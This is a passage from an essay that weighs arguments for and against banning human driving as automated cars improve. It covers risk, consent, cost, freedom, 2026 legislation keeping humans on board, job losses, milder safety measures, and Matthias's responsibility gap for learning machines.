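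Bhargava and Berkey accept that the two differences in risk need not be the same size. They still hold that, once their conditions are met, choosing to drive would be "morally on a par" with choosing to drive drunk today. But people may be confident that drunk driving is wrong partly because it is so dangerous. Someone can condemn it and still think the sober driver's extra 0.1 is too small to matter.

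### Can a tiny risk per trip justify a ban?

In *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive*, Ratoff (2022) argues that the risk human drivers pose to others doesn't justify prohibiting human driving. He accepts that people have a right not to be exposed to significant unnecessary risks, but thinks that exposing them to small ones doesn't violate it. For example, someone who runs on the pavement instead of a treadmill slightly endangers passers-by but doesn't wrong them.

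Ratoff then compares a commute with a drive for fun. If driving carries a risk of 1 and riding in an automated car carries a risk of 0.2, a commuter who drives adds only 0.8, because the commute would carry some risk either way. A person who drives for fun instead of watching television adds the full 1. Ratoff concludes that if the person driving for fun wrongs nobody, the commuter can't be wronging anybody either.

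The comparison is valid, but a supporter of a ban can use it to argue the opposite. Bhargava and Berkey accept that driving on public roads only for pleasure is often wrong even today. Müller and Gogoll also deny that the danger from traffic is too small to matter. Anyone who is sure that a Sunday drive is morally acceptable will side with Ratoff, but neither side can prove its starting assumption.

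The risk looks very different depending on how much driving we count. In 2014, 32,675 people died on American roads over 3,026 billion vehicle miles. Ratoff gives the rate as one death per 1.08 million miles, but his totals work out to one per 93 million, so a single trip is even safer than his rate suggests. The table assumes, for illustration, that automated cars would cut deaths by 80 percent.

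| Driving replaced | Distance | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 10 miles | About 1 in 12 million trips |
| One person's lifetime of driving | 500,000 miles | About 1 for every 230 people |
| All American driving in 2014 | 3,026 billion miles | About 26,000 |

Some of those who die are the drivers themselves, so a driver's risk of killing someone else is lower than these figures. But a lifetime risk of perhaps one in several hundred is still hard to call trivial.

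Whether a driver has wronged a pedestrian may depend on the risk of that single trip. But legislators make rules for everyone's trips at once, so they have good reason to consider the total risk. Ratoff himself supports the law requiring cars to have indicator lights. He says that hand signals would add far more risk than choosing to drive does, but he gives no figures, and signalling by hand on one trip probably adds only a tiny risk as well. If the total risk justifies requiring indicators, it can also count in favour of restricting driving. A restriction on driving would still need more justification, because it would take much more away from drivers than requiring indicators does.

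### Consent and the people outside the car

Drivers endanger one another, and each gains something in return. Müller and Gogoll use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that people don't accept a risk of this size without some form of compensation. In traffic, the compensation could be that everyone gets to drive.

The argument that drivers agree to accept risk from one another works best between people who drive about equally often. A child walking to school is exposed to the danger without ever driving. Pedestrians do benefit from buses, deliveries and ambulances, but automated vehicles could eventually provide these services with less risk. The drivers' agreement therefore can't justify the danger to people on foot.

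The exchange of risk between road users also becomes less fair as automation spreads. When nine in ten travellers drive, most of the people a driver endangers also endanger that driver. If only one in ten still drives, most of the people endangered have given up driving and get nothing in return for the risk they bear. An arrangement that is fair in 2026 could therefore become unfair even if nobody drives worse than before.

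Drivers also give only limited consent to the risks that other drivers impose on them. A cleaner who has to drive to work at five in the morning hasn't agreed to those risks in the way a racing driver has. Everyone at a racetrack can choose to be there, so a ban could reasonably still let enthusiasts drive on one.

### Motorcycles, fast cars and unnecessary trips

A rule against avoidable risk might forbid much of what people now do on the road. Bhargava and Berkey limit the rule to risks to other people. Under their version, people can still pursue any legitimate purpose, but they must do so in a safer way if that adds little burden for them.

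Motorcycles are dangerous mainly to their riders, and under the rule that danger is not a reason to prohibit them. The argument for banning human driving applies to motorcycles only if they endanger others more than automated cars do. If they don't, the ban would need an exception for them.

Large cars are a harder case, because a pedestrian is generally worse off if a heavy sport utility vehicle hits them than if a small car does. Bhargava and Berkey reply that a small car isn't an equal substitute, since a large car can carry or tow more and protects its occupants better when many other cars are large. But they accept that when neither advantage matters, someone who owns both a Hummer, a huge military-style car, and a small car should not take the Hummer into an area with many pedestrians and almost no other traffic.

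Sparrow and Howard admit that the law tolerates deaths that lower speed limits would prevent, and that the public hasn't demanded devices that stop cars speeding. They think self-driving cars will be different because people see a speed limiter as taking something away from the driver and automation as adding something. They may be right about the politics, but this doesn't explain why refusing a limiter would be morally better than refusing to let the car drive. Müller and Gogoll note that even on the German Autobahn, which has no general speed limit, a driver can be liable for a crash in which excessive speed was a major factor.

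The rule allows most unnecessary trips, such as going to the cinema, if people take the safer car. It doesn't require everyone to take the bus today, because buses are often slower and less flexible. Driving for its own sake is the exception, since an automated car can't provide the pleasure of driving. Bhargava and Berkey consider this a modest loss and point out that enjoying alcohol doesn't excuse drunk driving.

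Many people will find it too strict to condemn a quiet Sunday drive. They could avoid condemning it by requiring a larger difference in risk before an act counts as wrong, but Ratoff's comparison shows that a threshold high enough to permit the Sunday drive would also permit the commute.

### Who has an acceptable substitute?

Bhargava and Berkey's definition includes only Level 5 vehicles, which can drive anywhere a person could. No such vehicle exists in 2026. Sparrow and Howard would accept a Level 4 car that could drive in North American or European cities and on sealed country roads. Today's robotaxis don't meet this standard either, because they operate only in much smaller areas.

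An automated car can still be an acceptable substitute for a particular trip. A San Francisco resident about to drive across the city could take a Waymo instead, but a farmer sixty miles from the nearest service could not. If there is a duty to use the safer car, it will start to apply at different times depending on where people live.

Whether people are justified in driving will also depend on what they can afford. Bhargava and Berkey compare the expense and inconvenience to each person of driving and of using an autonomous vehicle. They note that a ride costing 25 percent more may be a modest sacrifice for a rich passenger and a serious one for a poor passenger, and that an extra five dollars matters less on a long road trip than on a trip to the supermarket. People who already own an ordinary car may be justified in using it for years, because replacing it would be expensive.

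The exception is someone who wrongly buys an ordinary car when an automated one would have cost the same. Driving that car is now cheaper than buying another, but Bhargava and Berkey say this doesn't excuse the owner, who created the difference in cost by buying the wrong car. The point is reasonable but hard to turn into law, since two neighbours with identical cars could have different duties depending on what was for sale when each bought theirs.

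### The comparison with vaccination

Bhargava and Berkey use an analogy with compulsory vaccination to argue from a moral duty to a legal ban on human driving. An unvaccinated person can infect others and makes it harder to reach herd immunity, when enough people are immune that a disease can't easily spread. For especially contagious diseases, this requires more than 90 to 95 percent of the population to be immune. Bhargava and Berkey argue that automated cars likewise become more useful as more people adopt them, because the cars can communicate and coordinate with one another.

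The table uses European Commission figures for how many American lives automated cars might save each year. Its last column divides each increase in lives saved by the increase in the share of vehicles that are automated.

| Share of vehicles that are automated | Lives saved per year | Extra lives saved per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 | 110 |
| 50% | 9,600 | 213 |
| 90% | 21,700 | 303 |

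If these estimates are right, each new automated car does more good when many others are already on the road, and a person who refuses to switch reduces the benefit to those who have. But the estimates are forecasts published in 2018. Waymo has since achieved large safety gains in traffic where nearly everyone else is human, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on other people switching. This makes herd immunity a less useful comparison, though a human driver is still like an unvaccinated person in that each can directly harm the people they meet.

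Bhargava and Berkey think the case for a sales ban is even stronger than the case for compulsory vaccination. They argue that a ban doesn't require anyone to accept an injection, and that passengers face only a smaller amount of the same risks they faced as drivers. The second claim is doubtful. When a system failure stopped a robotaxi on a ring road in Wuhan, its passenger faced a danger that ordinary drivers rarely face. An intruder might also take control of a thousand automated cars at once, which can't happen with human drivers. Automation can therefore reduce the total risk while adding new kinds of risk. This makes a sales ban more like compulsory vaccination than Bhargava and Berkey allow, because vaccines also carry small risks that differ from those of the disease.

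A mandate has to be proportionate as well as beneficial. Dorf observes that the law usually requires products to be "safe enough", not as safe as the safest model on sale, so nobody has to buy a Volvo. He adds that the standard rises over time: few cars had indicator lights before the 1940s, but today nobody would defend selling a car without them. This history supports requiring new safety equipment more than it supports banning human driving, because a ban would remove an activity that people value and a government might get much of the benefit by milder means.

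### What each kind of ban would require

People who say that human driving should end may mean anything from a private duty not to drive to a law that makes driving a crime. A restriction must meet more demanding conditions as it covers more people and places.

| Measure | What people could still legally do | What would need to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A moral duty not to drive | Drive anywhere | For this person and trip, an automated car is significantly safer for others and costs at most a little more |
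| A ban on selling new human-driven cars | Keep driving cars already on the road | Automated cars suit nearly all buyers of new cars, wherever they need to go |
| A ban on manually driving cars that can drive themselves | Drive cars without the technology | The system works safely on that road and in those conditions |
| A ban on certain roads | Drive elsewhere | Everyone who needs to use those roads has another good way to do so |
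| A general ban on public roads | Drive on private land | Good substitutes exist everywhere, for everyone, and people can still travel when a fleet fails |

Evidence that autonomous vehicles are safer isn't enough to establish even a moral duty to use them. *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a right action isn't necessarily a duty, because it may be one of several right actions. Taking a robotaxi could be admirable even if driving isn't wrong. To show that driving is wrong, a supporter must also defend the premise that imposing avoidable risk is wrong.

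A sales ban would take effect slowly. Sparrow and Howard cite figures, now about a decade old, that put the average age of cars at about 10 years in Europe and 11 in the United States, so many human-driven cars would stay on the road long after the ban began. Bhargava and Berkey would also let people keep buying used cars for a time. If automated cars are safer, more people would die because of the delay, but people would not have to replace a car they had just bought. Bhargava and Berkey also ask manufacturers not to offer a manual mode for pleasure, though they would allow one for places such as racetracks and construction sites.

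Banning manual driving in cars that can drive themselves looks like the easiest measure to justify, because the driver already has the substitute and pays nothing extra to use it. However, the ban could backfire by giving people who want to keep driving a reason to avoid cars with the safer technology. Also banning the sale of new cars without that technology would remove this option for new-car buyers, but automated cars would then have to suit nearly all of them.

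UnHerd (2019) expected governments to prohibit human driving gradually, starting either in places such as city centres and streets near schools, or at high speeds and in hazardous conditions. Starting with places is easier because a robotaxi service can map one city centre and test its cars there, and city centres have many pedestrians to protect. Hazardous weather could be the worst starting point, because an automated car may be much safer than human drivers in sunshine but less safe in snow.

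A general ban has the hardest conditions to meet, because it would need substitutes for human driving that work for farmers as well as city residents, and in winter as well as summer. It would also remove human-driven cars as a backup. When robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, people could still get around in human-driven cars. Under a general ban, a similar failure could leave them with no car they were allowed to drive.

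Sparrow and Howard raise the possibility of banning human driving even earlier, before driverless cars are safe enough to share the roads with human drivers. If driverless cars had the roads to themselves, they might at that stage be safer than today's human drivers, and a ban could save tens of thousands of lives. But Sparrow and Howard admit that it would be difficult to establish in advance what roads without human drivers would be like, and a government would be imposing the most drastic measure when it had the least evidence to support it.

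### Is any government proposing a ban in 2026?

No government appears to have proposed banning human driving in 2026. Many American legislators instead want a law that keeps a human in the vehicle. Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026) reports that New York state senator Luis Sepulveda wants every vehicle for hire to have a human at the wheel who is "engaged in the task of driving". His main aim is to protect drivers' jobs.

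Colorado's legislature voted to require a licensed driver in automated lorries weighing more than 26,000 pounds, and Alaska's lower house passed a bill to require a qualified human in those above 10,000 pounds (Land Line, *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks*). A Minnesota proposal would have required a licensed operator in the driver's seat of automated lorries of any weight (Land Line, *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs*, 2026).

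Politicians who want more driverless cars haven't called for a ban either. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* describes a bill that would let robotaxis carry passengers in Washington but cap them at 800. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* reports that a draft bill in Congress would prevent regulators from requiring manual controls in driverless vehicles that carry only goods. This would allow lorries without a cab, but people could still drive ordinary ones.

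In December, Chad Clifford, a Colorado state representative who wants police to be able to ticket driverless cars, told KUNC, "We're not giving deference to a machine driving over humans driving" (*Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*, 2026).

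## Freedom, fairness and less drastic alternatives to a ban

A ban on human driving would affect several freedoms in different ways. Automated cars may preserve or even widen people's freedom to get where they want to go, but any ban would restrict their freedom to do the driving themselves. People also have an interest in travelling without a company or government tracking them, refusing to carry them or changing their route. Someone who drives an old car has much more of this independence than a robotaxi passenger.

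### What people value in driving

Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, favour a gradual ban, but they describe several things it would take away. Cars have symbolic value beyond their usefulness, and driving is social because drivers constantly have to judge and make room for strangers. They also quote "I drive exactly the way I am", which the Dutch psychologist D. J. van Lennep wrote in 1969.

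They also note that the driving licence is probably the most widely held government licence, and that the American requirements are inclusive. Most people therefore share the road on similar terms, although some can't drive because of their health or because they can't afford to. Automated traffic could be less equal. For example, if bookings to cross junctions were auctioned, richer passengers could cross first.

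Seidman and Gaon accept that these concerns may be little more than sentimental. A racetrack would preserve some of the pleasure of driving, at least for people who could afford to go there. The social side of driving would mostly disappear, along with its aggression and risk-taking. The pleasure of driving is probably too weak a reason to accept many extra deaths, but driving also gives people mobility and independence, which are harder to replace.

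### A blind passenger and a rural resident

A blind woman can't drive, so a ban on driving would take no existing freedom from her. A robotaxi could let her travel at any hour without asking a friend. Supporters say robotaxis also reduce the risk of assault and discrimination, so she might prefer one to a taxi. But a robotaxi may be useless to her if it stops across the street, whereas a taxi driver can call out to her or guide her to the door. The robotaxi bill that failed in Washington in November included accessibility requirements, according to FOX 5 DC.

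Her case supports allowing robotaxis, but it supports a ban on human driving much less, because she gains her new freedom whether or not her neighbours still drive.

A general ban would restrict the freedom of movement of a man whose mountain village is outside the operating conditions of every automated driving system. Exempting village roads would solve only part of his problem, because the hospital is in the city. He could switch to a robotaxi at the city boundary, if there were parking and he were well enough. A car with both an automated system and manual controls would suit him better, because he could drive it in the mountains and let it drive in the city. Removing steering wheels from all new cars would rule out that solution.

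Automation could also eventually improve the village's bus service. O'Malley argues that the driver is the largest cost of running a bus or taxi, so without drivers a rural bus could run several times an hour and through the night. Even a rarely used 4 am bus would make it easier to live without a car, because people would know they could get home. This is a forecast, and cheaper buses would help only if they could handle snowy mountain roads.

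### Refused rides and travel records

Suppose a protester orders a robotaxi to a demonstration and the app shows the destination as unavailable. The police may have asked the company to keep cars away from the crowd, a reasonable request that delays her only a few minutes if the car can drop her three streets away. But the company may instead have blocked her account because she attends protests, which would harm her much more, and she may not be able to tell which has happened.

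Police can stop a person from driving down a street, but they usually need a visible barrier or officer. A robotaxi company can close the street to its cars by changing a map. Cities will sometimes need companies to do this. Washington council members who voted against the robotaxi bill mentioned motorcades and protests among the city's particular challenges, according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

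Refusing to carry a protester does more harm under a ban on human driving, because she can't drive herself instead. Competition between companies would help if only one refused her, but not if the government ordered all of them to. A law could let companies stop serving a place for everyone, but exclude individuals only for specific reasons, such as damaging a car. It could also require them to give the reason and let the passenger appeal to a human reviewer.

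Changing a passenger's route raises similar questions. A detour around a crash helps the passenger, while one that relieves traffic elsewhere may make her trip longer. Sending her past a shop because it pays the company is an abuse. Passengers can't tell these detours apart unless the company explains the reason for each one.

Seidman and Gaon noted that drivers had some anonymity while cameras and tracking devices were uncommon in private cars, and thought this encouraged bad behaviour on the road. Phones and number-plate cameras have since made it harder to drive unobserved, so automation is not the only threat to privacy. But a robotaxi company has to know where each trip starts and ends, and it can link every trip to an account. It may need to keep recordings of a crash for years, but it doesn't need to keep a record of a passenger's visit to a clinic for that long.

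Owning the car gives only partial protection. Buyers of Tesla's Cybercab will still depend on the company's service areas and subscription, and a ban on human driving would leave them with no alternative if Tesla cut them off.

### Leaving ahead of a wildfire

People fleeing a wildfire need all of these freedoms at once. Suppose a town of 4,000 people has a single lane leading out, which carries 1,800 cars an hour. If the residents own 1,600 cars, everyone can leave in about 53 minutes, provided that traffic keeps moving. If they depend instead on 200 shared robotaxis that each carry four people and take an hour for the round trip, the last group waits four hours to leave.

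The delay comes from sharing cars, so it would disappear if the residents owned automated cars. Those cars would still have to drive through thick smoke, perhaps without a data connection, and obey an officer directing them onto the wrong side of the road. A family whose car stopped driving itself would want a steering wheel. Yet a blind couple whose automated car worked in those conditions could leave without waiting for a neighbour.

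When a town is evacuating from a fire, a traffic operator might send a family down a slower road so that the whole town gets out sooner. This may be justified if the operator knows where the fire is, but the family needs some way to leave that route if flames block it.

A steering wheel is of little use if nobody in the car can drive well. Bainbridge argues that skills fade without use, and someone who hasn't driven for ten years would have to start driving again in smoke and heavy traffic. An emergency mode limited to 30 km/h would make errors less dangerous and still let people travel 15 kilometres in half an hour. Regular practice would help more, but many people would skip it unless the law required it. Skills could also fade without a ban if people got used to letting their cars drive.

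### People who can't replace their car

Removing the driver makes taxis and buses cheaper because there are no driver's wages to pay. It doesn't make private trips cheaper in this way, because people who drive themselves aren't paid.

In an invented example, a cleaner drives 8,000 miles a year in a car worth $5,000 and spends $4,000 a year to run it. After a ban, a robotaxi at $1.50 a mile would cost her $12,000 a year. She would pay $8,000 more for the same travel, and her car would lose most of its value because nobody could legally drive it. At 50 cents a mile, the robotaxi would cost the same as running her car.

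A government could compensate her or let her keep driving her current car. If the ban mainly protects other people, it is fair for them to bear some of the cost. A ban that applied only to new cars would hurt her less at first, but used cars could become scarcer and more expensive before automated cars became affordable.

### How many driving jobs are at stake?

Most estimates of the jobs at risk are counts of the people who now hold them. Veronique de Rugy of the Mercatus Center, who opposes slowing the rollout of driverless cars, writes in the Los Angeles Times that more than 4 million Americans drive for a living, but gives no source. Luis Sepulveda, the New York state senator behind a bill to keep drivers in vehicles for hire, told Reason that robotaxis would eliminate over 100,000 jobs "almost overnight". Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* cites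 an industry figure of 362,000 trucking jobs in Pennsylvania, where the lower house has voted for a study of possible job losses.

Drivers seem unlikely to lose their jobs "almost overnight". *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that robotaxis will have about 8 percent of the American ride-hailing market by 2030, up from less than 1 percent in 2025. If the market didn't grow and New York matched the average, 100,000 drivers would lose 8 percent of their trips, the equivalent of 8,000 jobs. The loss would be larger in cities where robotaxis are concentrated. It could also start as lower earnings for all drivers, because they are generally paid by the trip.

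De Rugy compares drivers to bank tellers, who moved to other work when cash machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more branches. She suggests that a lorry driver could become a fleet supervisor or remote operator. Some drivers will, but Waymo employs few remote assistants for the size of its fleet, and about half of them are in the Philippines. Cleaning, repair and loading will provide other jobs, though not necessarily for the same people or at the same pay.

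The unions' demands range from delaying driverless vehicles to requiring a driver in every vehicle. In Britain, the GMB union wants a slower rollout, with time to plan for the effect on taxi and private hire drivers, O'Malley reports. Jaime Contreras of 32BJ SEIU, which opposed the Washington bill, told FOX 5 DC that he would keep robots out of the city if he could, but that the union wanted protections for workers rather than an end to innovation. In California, the Teamsters, who represent many lorry drivers, have sued several state agencies over rules for self-driving lorries, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

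Union pressure has helped block plans to allow driverless cars in several places. Streetsblog's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* reports that in February New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a plan to let cities such as Buffalo opt into driverless trials. The plan's opponents included unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group that Uber supports. In Massachusetts, the governor's office dropped a provision to legalise driverless ride services after a union of more than 70,000 app drivers objected, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.

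### Rules that keep a human on board

Some politicians would go further and require a person in the driver's seat.

| Place | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | A human behind the wheel and driving in every automated vehicle for hire | In a Senate committee in September 2026 |
| Minneapolis | A licensed monitor in every robotaxi, with access to the controls and at least the minimum wage | Passed 7–6 on 1 October, then vetoed by the mayor |
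| Washington, D.C. | Robotaxis without a driver, up to 800 in total | Failed 3–3 in committee on 12 November |

On 15 October, the Minneapolis council tried to override the veto but got only seven of the nine votes it needed. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that supporters will try again. Neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study instead, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

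Supporters give safety and jobs as reasons, often in the same sentence. Robin Wonsley, a Minneapolis council member, said the ordinance was about "public safety and protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation", according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. To separate the two reasons, one can ask whether a supporter would still want the rule if the cars were perfectly safe, or if every displaced driver had an equally good job.

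New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9038A* (2026) fits the jobs argument better than the safety argument. It covers only vehicles for hire, although a private driverless car could hit a pedestrian just as easily. Read literally, it also requires a human to drive rather than only watch, so a company could comply only by running an ordinary taxi.

The safety argument for a monitor depends on the monitor intervening in time. When New York considered a similar rule for heavy lorries in 2023, the union official Louis Picani said that with a human operator present, the software's errors "become easily preventable", according to the New York State Senate. A monitor would prevent some crashes, but research on supervision gives little reason to expect that preventing them would be easy.

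Drivers also do work besides steering. The lorry driver Vincent Galante asked News 12 whether a computer could get out and tighten a loose chain on a load. This is a good reason to have somebody available to inspect loads, though that person doesn't necessarily need to drive.

California's SB 1246 addresses safety without requiring a person in every car. From July 2028 it will require companies to provide local technicians who can go to incidents, and to notify local governments when a whole system fails. It also sets rules on where remote drivers work and how they are licensed. Labour organisations and emergency workers supported it, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

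Waymo called the Minneapolis ordinance a "de facto ban", and the likely costs support that description. Paying a monitor $16 an hour for 16 hours a day would cost about $93,000 per car per year. Such a rule would protect existing drivers mainly by keeping robotaxis out, and would create few monitoring jobs.

Taxing robotaxis would cost the companies less than a ban and let the service operate. Washington's original bill included a tax of 15 cents a mile, partly to retrain ride-hail drivers, according to Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*. The tax on a car driven 55,000 miles a year, roughly what Waymo's cars seem to average, would be $8,250. A later version of the bill gave ride-hail drivers collective bargaining rights, but three of the committee's six members still voted against it. One of the three, Zachary Parker, said he supported robotaxis but worried about existing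 jobs and whether the new ones would go to the people who lost work.

### How many lives does delay cost?

Opponents of these rules reply that delay kills people. In Reason, John Stossel says that politicians who slow down self-driving cars have "blood on their hands", because about 100 Americans die in car crashes every day. De Rugy puts the annual toll at 36,640.

One city's delay affects only a tiny part of that total. If Washington's 800 robotaxis each drove 55,000 miles a year, they would cover 44 million miles. At the rates in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about one fatal crash and 66 injury crashes over that distance. Ibrahim cites the same study's finding that Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. A year's delay would mean about 53 more injury crashes if every robotaxi mile replaced a human one, or about 20 if half the miles were empty. Both estimates assume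 robotaxis would be as safe in Washington as Waymo has been elsewhere.

A national delay could lead to far more deaths. Suppose that automated cars will eventually prevent 80 percent of American road deaths, or about 29,000 a year. If every stage of their adoption comes a year late, about 29,000 more people will die in total, though few of them in the first year. A single city's refusal probably wouldn't delay adoption nationally, but refusals in many large cities might slow the whole industry.

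The argument about delay applies to rules that keep out cars already safer than human drivers. Whether a particular company's cars are safe enough is a separate question. The argument also doesn't justify a ban on human driving, since Washington could have admitted 800 robotaxis without taking away anyone's licence. What the public owes people who lose their work remains open, and a city that accepts the argument can still tax the robotaxis and pay those drivers.

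### What opinion polls measure

Americans remain wary of self-driving cars. In a Pew Research Center poll in February 2026, 71 percent said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in one, according to Rogelberg. Seidman and Gaon cite a 2018 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, in which 71 percent were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. Neither account includes the sample size or the full question.

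A person can be uncomfortable without being afraid, so the matching percentages don't show that opinion has stayed the same. We also can't tell from the results how many people want the law to require a human on board, or how many would ban human driving. Someone who would never ride in a robotaxi may be happy to let a neighbour use one. A poll on a ban would have to specify which roads the ban covered, what the alternative would cost and whether people could keep their present cars.

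### Measures short of a ban

Governments can reduce the harm from human driving without banning it. The main options differ in which crashes they could prevent and what they leave people free to do.

| Measure | Crashes it could prevent | What people could still do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limiters | Those involving speeds above the limit | Drive anywhere within the limit | The legal speed can be too fast for ice or fog |
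| Alcohol interlocks, which require a breath test to start the car | Those involving drunk drivers | Drive anywhere when sober | They don't detect tiredness or phone use |
| Automatic emergency braking | Those where the car detects something ahead in time | Drive as before | Many older cars don't have it |
| Stricter licensing and repeat tests | Those involving poor skills or eyesight | Drive after passing | People who fail may have no other transport |
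| Better public transport | Those on trips that people stop driving | Drive or take the bus | It is expensive where few people live |
| Automated-only lanes | Those between human-driven and automated cars in the same lane | Drive in the other lanes | They take space from everyone else |

A 2021 opinion article in CleanTechnica argues that choice and driver aids could achieve most of what a ban would. In its examples, a terrified driver in a badly dented car would gladly give up driving if robotaxis were cheap, especially if her insurance was expensive. Another woman, who has driven almost 500,000 miles and caused one minor collision, at 18, could keep driving with automatic braking and take a robotaxi when she was tired or had been drinking.

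The article gives no figures for the benefit, and it assumes that bad drivers dislike driving. Some do, but some young men are dangerous drivers partly because they enjoy speeding. The article would rely on the police to deal with people who race on public roads. A speed limiter would do more, because it would work on every trip.

The IIHS estimates that better perception and sober, wakeful driving would prevent about a third of crashes, and this is the best available guide to the possible benefit. Interlocks and automatic braking would prevent only some of those crashes, while limiters could prevent some of the rest.

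Any progress with these measures weakens the case for a ban. Suppose human drivers have an average risk of 1 and automated cars 0.2, so that a ban today would reduce the risk by 0.8. If milder measures prevented the full third of crashes, the human average would fall to 0.67. If limiters then prevented a third of the rest, it would fall to 0.44, and a ban would reduce it by only 0.24 more. That smaller benefit might still be worth the loss of freedom, which would be just as large.

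Most of this equipment would spread slowly if governments required it only in new cars. Interlocks are easier to fit to existing cars, and a court can order one for a person with a drink-driving conviction without restricting anyone else.

Automated-only lanes can do harm if they are introduced too early. On a three-lane motorway where a tenth of the cars are automated, reserving one lane would leave the other 90 percent with two lanes, each carrying 35 percent more traffic than before. The reserved lane would carry as much traffic as each of the others only when about a third of the cars were automated, unless the city also let buses use it.

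## Who is responsible when no human was driving

More crashes will involve a car that nobody was driving, whatever governments decide about human driving. People will still ask who is responsible, and they may mean several things by that.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and a motorcyclist behind it falls and breaks a wrist. The braking caused the fall, perhaps together with the motorcyclist's short following distance. But nobody is to blame unless they acted wrongly or carelessly. An insurer can compensate the motorcyclist even if everyone behaved reasonably. The motorcyclist may also want to know why the car braked for a bag, and only the company has the recordings that could show this.

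People can get compensation, an explanation or punishment of those at fault without getting the other two. After the Wuhan outage, Apollo Go compensated a stranded passenger, but five months later its owner, Baidu, still hadn't said why the cars had stopped. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB published a detailed explanation, but it has no power to punish anyone or award damages.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

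Who is to blame for harm caused by an ordinary machine depends largely on its instructions. In them, the manufacturer explains what the machine will do, and so passes control of it to the operator. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses the example of a candle. If someone burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way, they are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

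Matthias argues that machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. We can justly blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. A learning machine gets part of its behaviour from data and experience, not from instructions that a programmer wrote.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can foresee or control a particular act that results from this learning.
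4. We therefore can't justly blame anyone for that act.

Matthias adds that society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, and he lists traffic control among his examples. He concludes that we face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

The second step depends on how the software works. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, so engineers can test how it behaves but can't read those numbers as they would a list of rules. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, so they have to make mistakes. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on experience it gained after landing.

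The argument fits machines that keep learning while in use better than it fits a car whose software changes only when the company sends an update. The company can spend months testing the exact version it will release. It still can't foresee everything the car will do, but it has much more control than the maker of the Mars vehicle.

Matthias also says that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the gap look wider than it is. A company can owe compensation for a crash it couldn't have foreseen, so the argument is strongest when it is only about blame.

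### Choosing a known risk

A robotaxi company can estimate how many people its cars will injure, even though it can't predict which cyclist its software will misjudge. If Waymo's injury crash rate stays the same, its cars will have about 67 such crashes in the next 100 million miles.

Matthias anticipates this reply and says a statistic doesn't guarantee that a machine won't make an error, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible when it does. But we often blame people who took a risk without knowing whom it would hurt. Drunk drivers can't foresee which pedestrian they will hit, and by the time of the crash they may be too drunk to control the car, but we blame them because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, we can blame people for what a robotaxi does because of their earlier decision to put it on the road.

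This reply doesn't show that someone is to blame for all 67 crashes. If the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers would, and the company has fixed the faults it could reasonably find, putting them on the road may have been the right decision. But a company that knew its cars misjudged cyclists at dusk and kept running them every evening would deserve blame. Matthias himself allows that a seller might be responsible for failing to warn buyers about a danger.

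### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Hundreds of people may contribute to a robotaxi's behaviour. One labels images, another sets a following distance, and a manager approves the release. Individuals can still be to blame when their collective work goes wrong. If five engineers notice the same fault and each assumes another will report it, all five have failed.

People can also accept responsibility for something they don't control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions someone who makes an important decision by tossing a coin. This person can't control how the coin lands, but can't blame the coin for the result either. A robotaxi company could similarly announce that it will take responsibility for whatever its cars do.

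Such a promise works well for compensation and explanations, but less well for blame, because a manager who volunteers to take the blame for an unavoidable crash still hasn't done anything wrong. A promise also means less if the stronger party writes it for the weaker one. For example, Apollo Go's new terms have passengers accept the risk of network failure when they order a ride, even though they can't prevent such failures.

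### Harms that are nobody's fault

Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. In one example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician or anyone else, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance.

Accidents of this kind happen on roads too. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, even if braking starts instantly. If a child runs out 8 metres ahead, neither software nor a human driver can stop in time. The crash may be nobody's fault, unless someone chose that speed for a street where children often run out.

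A responsibility gap is therefore a harm that someone should answer for, although no one meets the conditions for blame. Such gaps are probably rarer than Matthias feared, since we can often blame an earlier decision. But a company can create them by dividing the work so that nobody knows enough to be at fault.

### Tracking and tracing

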